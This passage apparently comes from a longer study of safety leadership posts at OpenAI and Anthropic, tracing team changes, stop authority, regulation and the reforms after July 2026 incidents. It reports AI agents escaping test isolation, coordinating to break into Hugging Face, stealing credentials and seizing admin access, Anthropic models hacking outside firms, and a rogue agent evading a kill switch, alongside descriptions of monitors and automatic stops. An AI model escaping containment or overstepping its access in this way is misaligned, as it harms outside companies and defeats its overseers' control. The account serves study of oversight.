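After Deepwater Horizon, BP kept the same head of safety and gave him more power, and after the door plug failed at Boeing it was the chief executive who left. These cases count against the idea that companies create safety leadership posts mainly to have someone to blame, since such companies should tend to dismiss the holder after an accident and leave the powers of the post unchanged. Two companies are too few to settle the matter, and it may be more common for nobody to take the blame. One NASA worker complained to the Starliner investigators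 that, 11 months after the flight, no one in any organisation had been held accountable.

The possibility of blame can also be useful, because an officer who expects to answer for an accident has a strong reason to object beforehand, and a signature on a launch certificate records who accepted the risk. But the threat of blame helps only if the officer can refuse to sign and keep the job. Without authority to stop a launch or protection from dismissal, the officer's safest course is to protect their reputation by objecting in writing and let the launch go ahead, which leaves the crew at risk.

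## Safety leadership at AI developers up to the July 2026 incidents

NASA, Boeing and BP strengthened their safety posts after fatal accidents. The frontier AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic created safety posts in 2023, before any AI system had caused a large accident. These posts are a direct test of the wide claim that such roles appear only after a relevant incident somewhere. They also show what can happen to such posts when a company has no past disaster as a reminder of their purpose.

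### Teams for dangers that had not yet appeared

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI's methods at the time relied on people checking a system's work, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) predicted that these methods would fail once systems became much smarter than people. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and aimed to solve the problem in four years. It justified the effort by citing the risk of human extinction and mentioned no past incident.

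Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team together. Their posts only partly fit the definition of a safety leadership role. Sutskever belonged to top management but also had his duties as chief scientist. Leike worked on alignment full-time, but OpenAI already had an alignment team, so his new job was partly an extension of the old one. Both were responsible for research on future systems rather than for deciding whether the next model was safe to release.

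The Preparedness team, which OpenAI announced that October, is a better test. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, it would test whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and whether the models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. It would also write a policy for responding to its findings. Mądry (2023) was already using the title "Head of Preparedness" in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, his address to a Senate forum that December.

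Mądry's main duty was preventing catastrophic harm from OpenAI's own models. It is less certain whether he was senior enough, because OpenAI's announcement did not say who he reported to. However, a former senior employee later told Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power.

If the post was senior enough, it is a counterexample to both the wide claim and the strict one, as John Koskinen's post was before the year 2000. No AI model had yet helped to cause mass deaths or escaped human control. Earlier cyberattacks and biological weapons programmes do not support the wide claim, because they did not come from the same activity, building general-purpose AI models.

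Politics is a more likely trigger for OpenAI's Preparedness team than any accident. OpenAI linked the team to voluntary commitments that it and other leading developers had made in July 2023, and to an AI safety summit that the British government was about to hold. Companies wanted something to show at the summit, so it was effectively a deadline. This fits Meyer and Rowan's argument that organisations adopt offices because outsiders expect them. OpenAI may still have been sincere, since it had been discussing AI's dangers for years.

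### Anthropic's responsible scaling officer

Anthropic had created a similar position a few weeks before OpenAI announced the Preparedness team. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI in 2020, partly because they thought the company was putting commercial success ahead of safety. On 19 September 2023 Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling more dangerous models. The policy focused on catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, such as those with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023).

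The policy sorted models into levels of danger and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It also promised to appoint a responsible scaling officer, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy. The officer's job was to see that the company kept to the policy.

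In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it had published the policy because it considered such rules essential as models became more capable. Its stated reasons did not include an accident. It also credited ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, with inspiring its approach.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in October 2024 gave the officer considerable formal powers. The officer approved decisions about training and releasing models, and shared with the chief executive the final judgment on whether safeguards were good enough. Employees could also report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, so the officer did not depend entirely on managers for information.

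The position still fails the "main duty" test. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reports that its first holder was Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who was also chief technology officer. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over when Anthropic revised the policy in 2024. Both had large technical jobs besides checking compliance.

Colleagues would find it hard to ignore or dismiss a co-founder in this job, and he understands the models. Hyman Rickover's combined role in the naval reactor programme had similar advantages. But a chief science officer who also approves models has to judge work he helps direct, as NASA's safety representative at Johnson did when he assessed his own activities.

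There is some evidence that the system was more than symbolic. When Anthropic revised the policy in 2024, it admitted that it had completed some evaluations three days late and had kept unclear records. Companies that only want to reassure outsiders have little reason to publish such lapses. However, Anthropic said the lapses had posed minimal risk, so admitting them did it little harm.

A company can change the rules that its safety officer enforces. In February 2026, Anthropic published a heavily revised policy that dropped the unconditional promise to pause. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company had revised the policy several times in less than three years by the time version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. An officer who faithfully enforces each version may therefore be unable to prevent a release that an earlier version would have stopped.

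### Four years that became ten months

OpenAI's safety leadership roles changed much faster than Anthropic's. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team less than a year after creating it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Obsolete cites a Fortune report (2024) that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. If so, the team failed the budget check described in the previous section, because other people could withhold the resources it needed.

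OpenAI kept the title of head of preparedness for longer than anyone held the job. In July 2024 it moved Mądry to work on AI reasoning without announcing the change publicly. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, but stepped down the following March and joined a team working on healthcare as what he called an intern. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) says that he moved to lead recruiting, possibly after the internship.

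| Period | Head of preparedness | How the period ended |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | He took another job in the company |
| March 2025 to February 2026 | Nobody | OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro |

The post was therefore empty for nearly a third of the time between October 2023 and July 2026. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had divided the preparedness work among several teams after Candela left. It had also put decisions about safety rules under a committee of employees, the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal led the group, and its leaders were to serve one-year terms so that the group would combine experience with fresh views. Such a short term makes it harder for a leader to build influence than the long term of the director of Naval Reactors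 does.

Other safety staff were leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained. He said people had given up individually rather than left in a coordinated protest. His count is only a rough guide, because he was a critic of the company and no longer worked there. In October Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, also resigned, and the company disbanded his team.

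OpenAI was also losing executives of other kinds, so high turnover among its safety leaders does not by itself show that it neglected safety. In April 2026, for example, the company lost its product chief, the head of its video generator Sora and a chief technology officer on the same day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Comparing safety leaders with their colleagues is a fairer test. OpenAI's board formed a safety committee in May 2024 and appointed five senior employees to it. The heads of preparedness, safety systems and alignment science had left their posts by the end of November, while the head of security and the chief scientist were still in the same or similar jobs in April 2025.

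Five people are too few to prove that safety posts were less stable than others, but the difference is in the direction the critics would expect. Gizmodo suggests a more generous explanation, that the industry is young and the points at which developers need safety checks keep changing. This might explain why OpenAI reorganised its teams so often, but it explains less well why a post for preventing catastrophes stayed empty for ten months while the models became more capable.

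### The advertisement of December 2025

OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in late December 2025, at a salary of $555,000 plus shares. Sam Altman, the chief executive, warned that it would be "a stressful job". Some reports presented the post as new. One of them, Capacity's *Sam Altman creates OpenAI’s ‘head of preparedness’ role to tackle AI risks* (2026), linked it to growing concern about chatbots and teenage suicide.

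Several families had sued OpenAI that year. The parents of a California teenager who killed himself in April blamed his long conversations with ChatGPT. The New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to the chatbot, according to *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025). The lawsuits are allegations, but if ChatGPT contributed to even one of these deaths, an incident had already occurred when OpenAI advertised the post.

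The appointment probably filled an existing post rather than creating a new one. The title was two years old and two people had held it. OpenAI's advertisement, *Head of Preparedness*, describes an existing programme that the new head would "expand, strengthen, and guide". The best counterargument is that OpenAI had shared out the work and given the decisions to a committee, which comes close to abolishing the post. If it did abolish the post, hiring a new head counts as a second creation and supports the tendency claim. The strict and wide claims would still fail, because the post was first created before the deaths.

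OpenAI created the safety post in 2023, before the deaths. A researcher who started from the deaths and looked for the next safety appointment would have found one within a year, and might have concluded that OpenAI created the role only after people had died.

The deaths may still have affected when OpenAI filled the vacancy, since Altman mentioned harm to users' mental health when he advertised the job. But he also wrote about cyberattacks, biological risks and systems that improve themselves, and the job description names cyber and biological risks as examples without mentioning mental health. OpenAI had also warned that month that its upcoming models might pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. Expected dangers therefore explain the advertisement at least as well as past deaths do.

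OpenAI filled the post in February 2026 with Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic. Altman said he would work with Scandinaro on changes across the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. The same month, OpenAI disbanded its 16-month-old Mission Alignment team, which some journalists regarded as the successor to Superalignment. Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, became chief futurist and resigned in July.

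The salary suggests that OpenAI valued the job, but pay is a poor measure of power, as it was in the study of banks' risk officers. The job description makes the head of preparedness responsible for testing models, planning safeguards and ensuring that test results inform launch decisions, but it doesn't mention any power to stop a launch. It also places the post in the Safety Systems department, which had its own head, Johannes Heidecke. If Scandinaro reported to Heidecke, and Heidecke was not part of top management, the post was no longer senior enough to count as a safety leadership role.

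### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, full-time safety staff do not have the final power to stop a release. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide whether to follow them. The board's Safety and Security Committee can then delay a release.

The board committee began with much less independence. OpenAI (2024) announced it on 28 May, shortly after the Superalignment team's leaders left and as the company was starting to train a new model. Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors who led the committee, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. Its first task was to review OpenAI's safeguards within 90 days, and it could only make recommendations.

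The review led to a stronger committee. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would be independent of management and would have the authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman was leaving the committee. No accident came between the two versions of the committee, although the departures in May had brought public criticism.

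Of the five checks on authority, the committee does best on its reporting line and stop authority, and less well on access to information. Company leaders brief it on safety tests, so it may depend on the managers whose work it reviews, as the NASA office that signed launch certificates depended on the shuttle programme. The committee can also meet safety staff, which reduces this dependence if they feel able to speak openly.

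The members of OpenAI's safety committee have other jobs. Kolter, for example, runs a university department. Part-time members may struggle to keep up with frequent releases. O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee if it could hire staff.

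Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee has used its power. When O'Brien asked whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. Publishing the number of delays it has requested, without naming the models, would help outsiders judge its influence. A count of zero would be ambiguous, though, as it is for any safety officer.

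Four other developers published frameworks in 2025 that also left the final decision to senior managers or internal councils. Under Google DeepMind's framework, plans for handling a dangerous capability went to company councils for approval. At Microsoft, the decision belonged to the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates. At Meta, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. xAI came closer to making one person responsible, as it planned to name a "risk owner" for each main kind of danger, such as weapons of mass destruction.

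None of these four frameworks gave a full-time safety officer the power to stop a release on their own authority. Anthropic's officer came closest to this in 2024, but he was not full-time. The arrangements may work well if senior managers are cautious, but a competitor's launch puts pressure on the same managers who decide whether to delay a release.

### Laws without a disaster

OpenAI and Anthropic created their safety leadership posts before any law required them to. In April 2025, Obsolete reported that American developers were still subject only to voluntary commitments, which they could break without real consequences. OpenAI and Google had lobbied hard in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made some of these commitments binding.

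The European Union has since gone furthest in specifying who should be responsible for safety. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code presumes that a developer has divided responsibility properly if it does four things:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages severe risks.
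- The executives who run research or products are responsible for managing the risks their work creates.
- At least one other executive, who does not run research or products, supports and monitors that work.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit checks whether the whole system is adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

The third point describes an executive, such as a chief risk officer, whose job is very close to a safety leadership role. A developer that had no such executive and appointed one to follow the Code would be creating the post because of a mandate, as some small airlines did in the 1990s.

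California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is less specific. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance and use of outside assessors, but it does not require a particular officer or an independent audit. Illinois adopted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, too late to explain any of the posts described here.

The airline and bank rules followed crashes and a financial crisis, but no comparable AI disaster came before the European Code or the California law. GovAI describes developers' own safety frameworks as a foundation for the regulation that followed in California, New York and the EU. Lawmakers partly turned what some companies had already promised into a duty for all of them.

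This does not show that lawmakers would have acted without any precedent. Many were thinking of earlier technologies, and some remembered how slowly governments had responded to social media. But problems with those technologies don't count as relevant incidents, because they arose from different activities. If the Code led even one developer to create a senior safety post, that post would be further evidence against the wide claim. Nobody has yet shown that it did, and the developers most willing to follow such rules probably already had similar arrangements.

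Governments can also impose duties when a company needs something from them. In October 2025 OpenAI reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware over its plan to reorganise so that it could raise money more easily. The attorneys general made Kolter's oversight a central condition. He would sit on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and could attend all meetings of the for-profit company's board as an observer. According to O'Brien, Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

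Even so, the agreements probably made the committee harder to abolish. OpenAI could previously have dissolved it as easily as it had dissolved the Superalignment team, but doing so after the agreements would have broken a commitment to two states. OpenAI made that commitment because it needed approval, not because of an accident, although the attorneys general were also responding to years of criticism of its safety record.

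### Merging safety with research

On 10 July 2026, Wired reported that Heidecke was leaving OpenAI after two years as head of safety systems. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led some of the safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under her. OpenAI's agents began their attack on the AI company Hugging Face the next day, so the reorganisation cannot have been a response to it.

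Chen gave two reasons for the change. In a memo covered by PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), he said he wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. He told Wired that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

The argument for integration is that late safety checks can be weak. If a safety team first sees a model a week before launch, it can recommend little except a delay, which everyone else will resist. A team that works with researchers from the start can change the training data or remove a dangerous ability before anyone announces a launch date. It may also hear about problems that would never reach a separate department.

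The argument for keeping safety independent of research concerns disagreements between the two. Glaese is responsible for both, so she may have to choose between a research goal and a safety objection from her own staff. The Next Web reports a similar view from critics of the merger, who say a safety team inside research is less able to delay or block a product. Faster releases strengthen the argument because they leave less time for an objection to reach the board.

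Neither an integrated safety team nor a separate one is always better. Suppose an integrated team learns of 90% of dangerous flaws before launch and gets the launch delayed for half of those, while a separate team learns of 50% and gets the launch delayed for 90% of those. Both teams would then delay launches for 45% of dangerous flaws. Integration is better if OpenAI's main problem was that safety staff heard about dangers too late, but worse if managers already knew about the dangers and launched anyway.

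OpenAI's history gives some support to both diagnoses. One former employee told Obsolete that the company kept its safety procedures so compartmentalised that it was hard to know who was working on what. A merger might solve that coordination problem. But Leike had complained about the company's priorities, and moving safety staff closer to researchers does not change those.

OpenAI had made a similar change in September 2024, when it reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to create "tighter connections" between them. According to The Next Web, the 2026 merger was the second time in less than two years that the company had put safety under a research leader. The earlier change may have failed to solve the problem, or the company may have outgrown the new structure.

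Safety staff can work closely with researchers and still be independent of them. An AI developer could follow BP's approach after Deepwater Horizon by putting safety staff in every research team and letting someone outside research decide their pay, promotion and budget. Similarly, the European Code makes research leaders responsible for the risks they create and calls for a different executive to monitor them.

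OpenAI has signed that Code, and Glaese's combined job would not fit the description of the separate executive. The company could still meet the standard by giving the monitoring to someone else who is senior enough. Jain worked on safety full-time, but her post was temporary and she reported to an executive who also ran research. An interim head who hopes to get the job permanently has a reason to avoid a fight with someone who will help fill it.

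## Safety leadership at AI developers since the July 2026 incidents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They stole internal credentials from Hugging Face and copied several of its private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

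The announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) report in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and Anthropic had not noticed at the time. Meta disclosed its own incident soon afterwards.

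If the tendency claim is right, new safety posts should follow such incidents, but four months is too short to test this properly. Boeing created its first company-wide safety organisation 204 days after the second 737 MAX crash, and BP took about five months after Deepwater Horizon. By 18 November 2026, 130 days had passed since the attack on Hugging Face began. The developers had made other reforms by then, some of them expensive.

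### OpenAI's safety posts after the breach

OpenAI does not appear to have appointed a chief safety officer or announced a permanent head of safety systems by 18 November. In August a spokesperson called Saachi Jain, the interim head, "our head of safety", according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The phrase may mean she had the job permanently, or it may only have been shorthand. Either way, OpenAI would have filled an existing post rather than created one.

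Another safety post, OpenAI's head of preparedness, may have disappeared. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, and TNW based its article on that report. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In both accounts, senior staff divided the work by subject. Dylan Scandinaro, who had become head of preparedness in February, moved to studying the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. If nobody replaced him, OpenAI lost its post for catastrophic risks within weeks of its most serious known incident, which is the opposite of what the tendency claim predicts.

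The breach may have had little to do with this change. OpenAI described the change as streamlining, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. TNW also suggests that the change could help safety, because specialists who work beside engineers may spot problems that a central team would only record. The drawback is that nobody below Jain has the job of comparing different catastrophic risks.

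OpenAI strengthened its board-level oversight on 9 September, when Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at the company, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. His appointment added technical knowledge to a committee that already had stop authority. But he does not run OpenAI's safety work, so this is not a safety leadership role. Boeing's committee of directors, by contrast, led to a new safety organisation under a named executive.

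OpenAI also advertised jobs explaining its safety work to the public. Marketing Brew describes one for a "strategic narrative and impact lead", who would help senior leaders and outsiders understand the effect of the company's safety efforts. Such a spokesperson doesn't count as a safety leader. It's also unclear whether the breach prompted the advertisements, since Anthropic had advertised a job earlier in the year that partly involved presenting its AI as safe.

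### Pauses, monitors and automatic stops

OpenAI's main response was technical. Maundrill (2026) reports in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that the company paused some of its most advanced work that could run code or reach the internet, then added stricter isolation and continuous security tests. OpenAI also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

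OpenAI estimated in August that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A chief safety officer would have cost OpenAI far less and been easier to explain to outsiders, so the concern for appearances that Meyer and Rowan described is a poor explanation for the monitoring.

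eWeek reports that under a new rule, OpenAI halts a process that sets off a security alert if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Employees who are unsure therefore don't have to prove that something is wrong to get the process stopped, whereas Columbia's engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger.

By November OpenAI had automated more of these decisions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises OpenAI's 18 November account of its safeguards. If a research model reaches the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and pauses the work. A system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. Output from the most advanced research models also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable.

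These systems do part of the work of an officer with stop authority, and fear of dismissal can't influence them. But they can stop only what the monitors detect. People still have to decide what counts as an alarm, when to restart and whether to begin a risky project. OpenAI says that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release. How useful those reviews are depends on whether the reviewers can refuse approval.

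The technical response fits Cyert and March's theory that managers look for remedies close to where a problem appeared. Agents had escaped from isolated computers, so OpenAI improved the isolation. It also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, because much of the framework dated from 2023 and no longer suited models that could hack on their own. This rewrite is closer to the double-loop learning that Wood and colleagues found to be rare after chemical accidents.

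OpenAI also reacted strongly to a smaller escape. On 20 September its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. An organisation that treats near misses as successes would have fixed the error and carried on. The July breach probably made it easier to see this incident as a disaster that almost happened, and Tinsley and colleagues found that people become more careful when they see a near miss that way.

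### Which measures the breach caused

OpenAI had already started some of the changes that a reader of the autumn's news might put down to the breach.

| Measure at OpenAI | What existed before the breach | Likely effect of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams under a research leader | The decision itself | None |
| Pause of a long-running model, disclosed 20 July | Failures in internal use | Probably none |
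| Stricter isolation and monitoring of research | Weaker isolation, some monitoring | Strong |
| Pause of work on the Astra model, August | A rule requiring safeguards during development | Probably stricter safeguards |
| Outside assessors working inside the company | Outside testing of models | Probably deeper access |

The clearest case is the long-running model, which OpenAI had let employees use on open-ended problems, including mathematics. It misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved the model's alignment. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company had since restored limited internal access. All this became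 public on 20 July, nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began and a day before OpenAI disclosed it. The work would probably have taken longer than nine days, so OpenAI was already willing to pause a model because of how it behaved inside the company.

The reasons for the Astra pause are more mixed. On 7 August OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on Astra, an unreleased model that might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model at that level, whatever the plans for its release, so the rule would have applied without the breach. But the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves room for judgment, and OpenAI was likely to judge more strictly just after its agents had broken out of their test environment. Maundrill reports that the work was to stay paused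 until OpenAI had moved it to systems that met the new security standard.

OpenAI attributes a change in its policy positions to advances in AI capabilities rather than to the breach. In September its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills and reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". OpenAI has reason to prefer this explanation to one about its own failure. But models had improved enough that summer for capabilities to be a real motive too, and the breach itself was evidence of what the models could do. Lehane's argument is similar to Kingdon's theory of policy windows, and his title uses the same image.

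### David Robinson's criticism

Tom's Hardware reported that David Robinson, OpenAI's safety transparency lead, left in October and called the company's approach to safety reactive. He cited the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. He wanted AI companies to rely on safety experts from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation, which build in far more redundancy. He said that perhaps he should have stayed to argue for a change in the company's thinking, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible.

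OpenAI does not seem to have answered him directly. The closest it came to a reply was a month before his criticism, when Lehane wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop developing systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, "as we have done before". The account of 18 November gives examples, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Robinson's charge fits the isolation of research models well. Before July, OpenAI had relied on barriers that its agents proved able to cross, and the company says the incident showed that isolated computers alone could not contain highly capable models. The charge fits the Astra pause less well, because OpenAI stopped work over what tests suggested Astra could do, before Astra was known to have harmed anyone. The pause of the long-running model falls between the two, because OpenAI acted only after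 failures but found them during limited use that it was monitoring.

Nothing OpenAI has done since July settles Robinson's concern about irreversible failures, because the company could recover from every incident so far. OpenAI can answer that it now acts on small failures before they become large ones, but that does not address failures that cannot be reversed.

His proposal to borrow experts also has precedents. Amtrak hired its first chief safety officer and his successor from airlines. Airlines had learned from many crashes, and these hires let Amtrak use some of those lessons without having the same crashes itself. An AI developer could do the same, though experience with aircraft may help less with agents that look for ways around the barriers.

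### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic does not appear to have created a new senior safety post after its own breaches either. It moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. This is a substantial commitment, because the company gives up features those engineers would otherwise have built. But it puts more people on safety-related work without changing who has authority over that work.

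On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside an AI developer. Six days later the company chose the consulting firm Accenture for this work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the evaluators will have "access comparable to an employee's". They will be able to watch models in training, follow decisions about those models, talk directly to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

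Critics worry most about independence. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. NASA's safety offices had the same weakness in 1990. On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make evaluators "meaningfully independent". They wrote that AI companies should not own, govern or do other significant business with evaluators, and that payment must not depend on findings.

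A fixed fee would meet the last of those conditions. The condition about other business is harder for a consulting firm like Accenture, which helps companies and governments adopt AI and so has reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and would use its own funding. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

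As far as the announced terms show, embedded evaluators at Anthropic will not have the authority to stop training or releases. The company said it would keep training and releasing models while they worked, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Their influence would come from what they can report. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the details were still being worked out, so it is not yet clear whether Anthropic will give as much access as it promised.

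### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman quickly matched Amodei's pledge, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Eight months before the breach, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessment as critical to safety. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, tested closer access in a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system. They found several new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has since patched. The pilot began on the day OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the parties had probably arranged it earlier.

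CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each group in the pilot sent one researcher, whom OpenAI accompanied on site. The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors", its own term for embedded evaluators.

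| Assessor | What it will examine | Length | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Four months | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Covers only that run at first |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
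| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not stated | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

This is much more access than outsiders had in the summer. METR and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is at most 18 working days for three people, while Apollo's team of six would have about 480 in four months if all of them worked full-time. The summer's investigators had so much material that they had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents with worse judgment than their own, so the extra time should help considerably.

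The assessors still have far less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None would see OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may lead a worried employee to stay silent.

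Apollo negotiated some protection for its findings. thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers should at least learn where information is missing, which the summer pilot did not allow.

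thezvi raises a more basic objection, that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They will study models, tests and monitors rather than the company. Transluce may come closest. It hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, when OpenAI would share information on how test results affect its decisions to release models.

Some of the sharpest critics had worked on safety at OpenAI. The company had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access and asking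 colleagues why the auditors had to do this after Altman's public commitment. The three may have a grievance, but they had seen such arrangements from the inside. The dismissals, whatever the reasons for them, may make employees more careful about what they share with the new assessors.

OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. The company has a legitimate reason for caution, since an assessor could later join a rival and take trade secrets along. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another critic, called METR's assignment extremely narrow but thought the collaborations reasonable if they were a first step towards broader ones.

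The assessors do poorly on two of the five checks on authority. They cannot stop a launch, and since they work under short agreements, OpenAI can respond to an uncomfortable report by not inviting them back. An airline can also replace its director of safety, but the law requires it to appoint another. Freedman and Hadfield want something similar for AI. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to check whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits.

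### The White House accord

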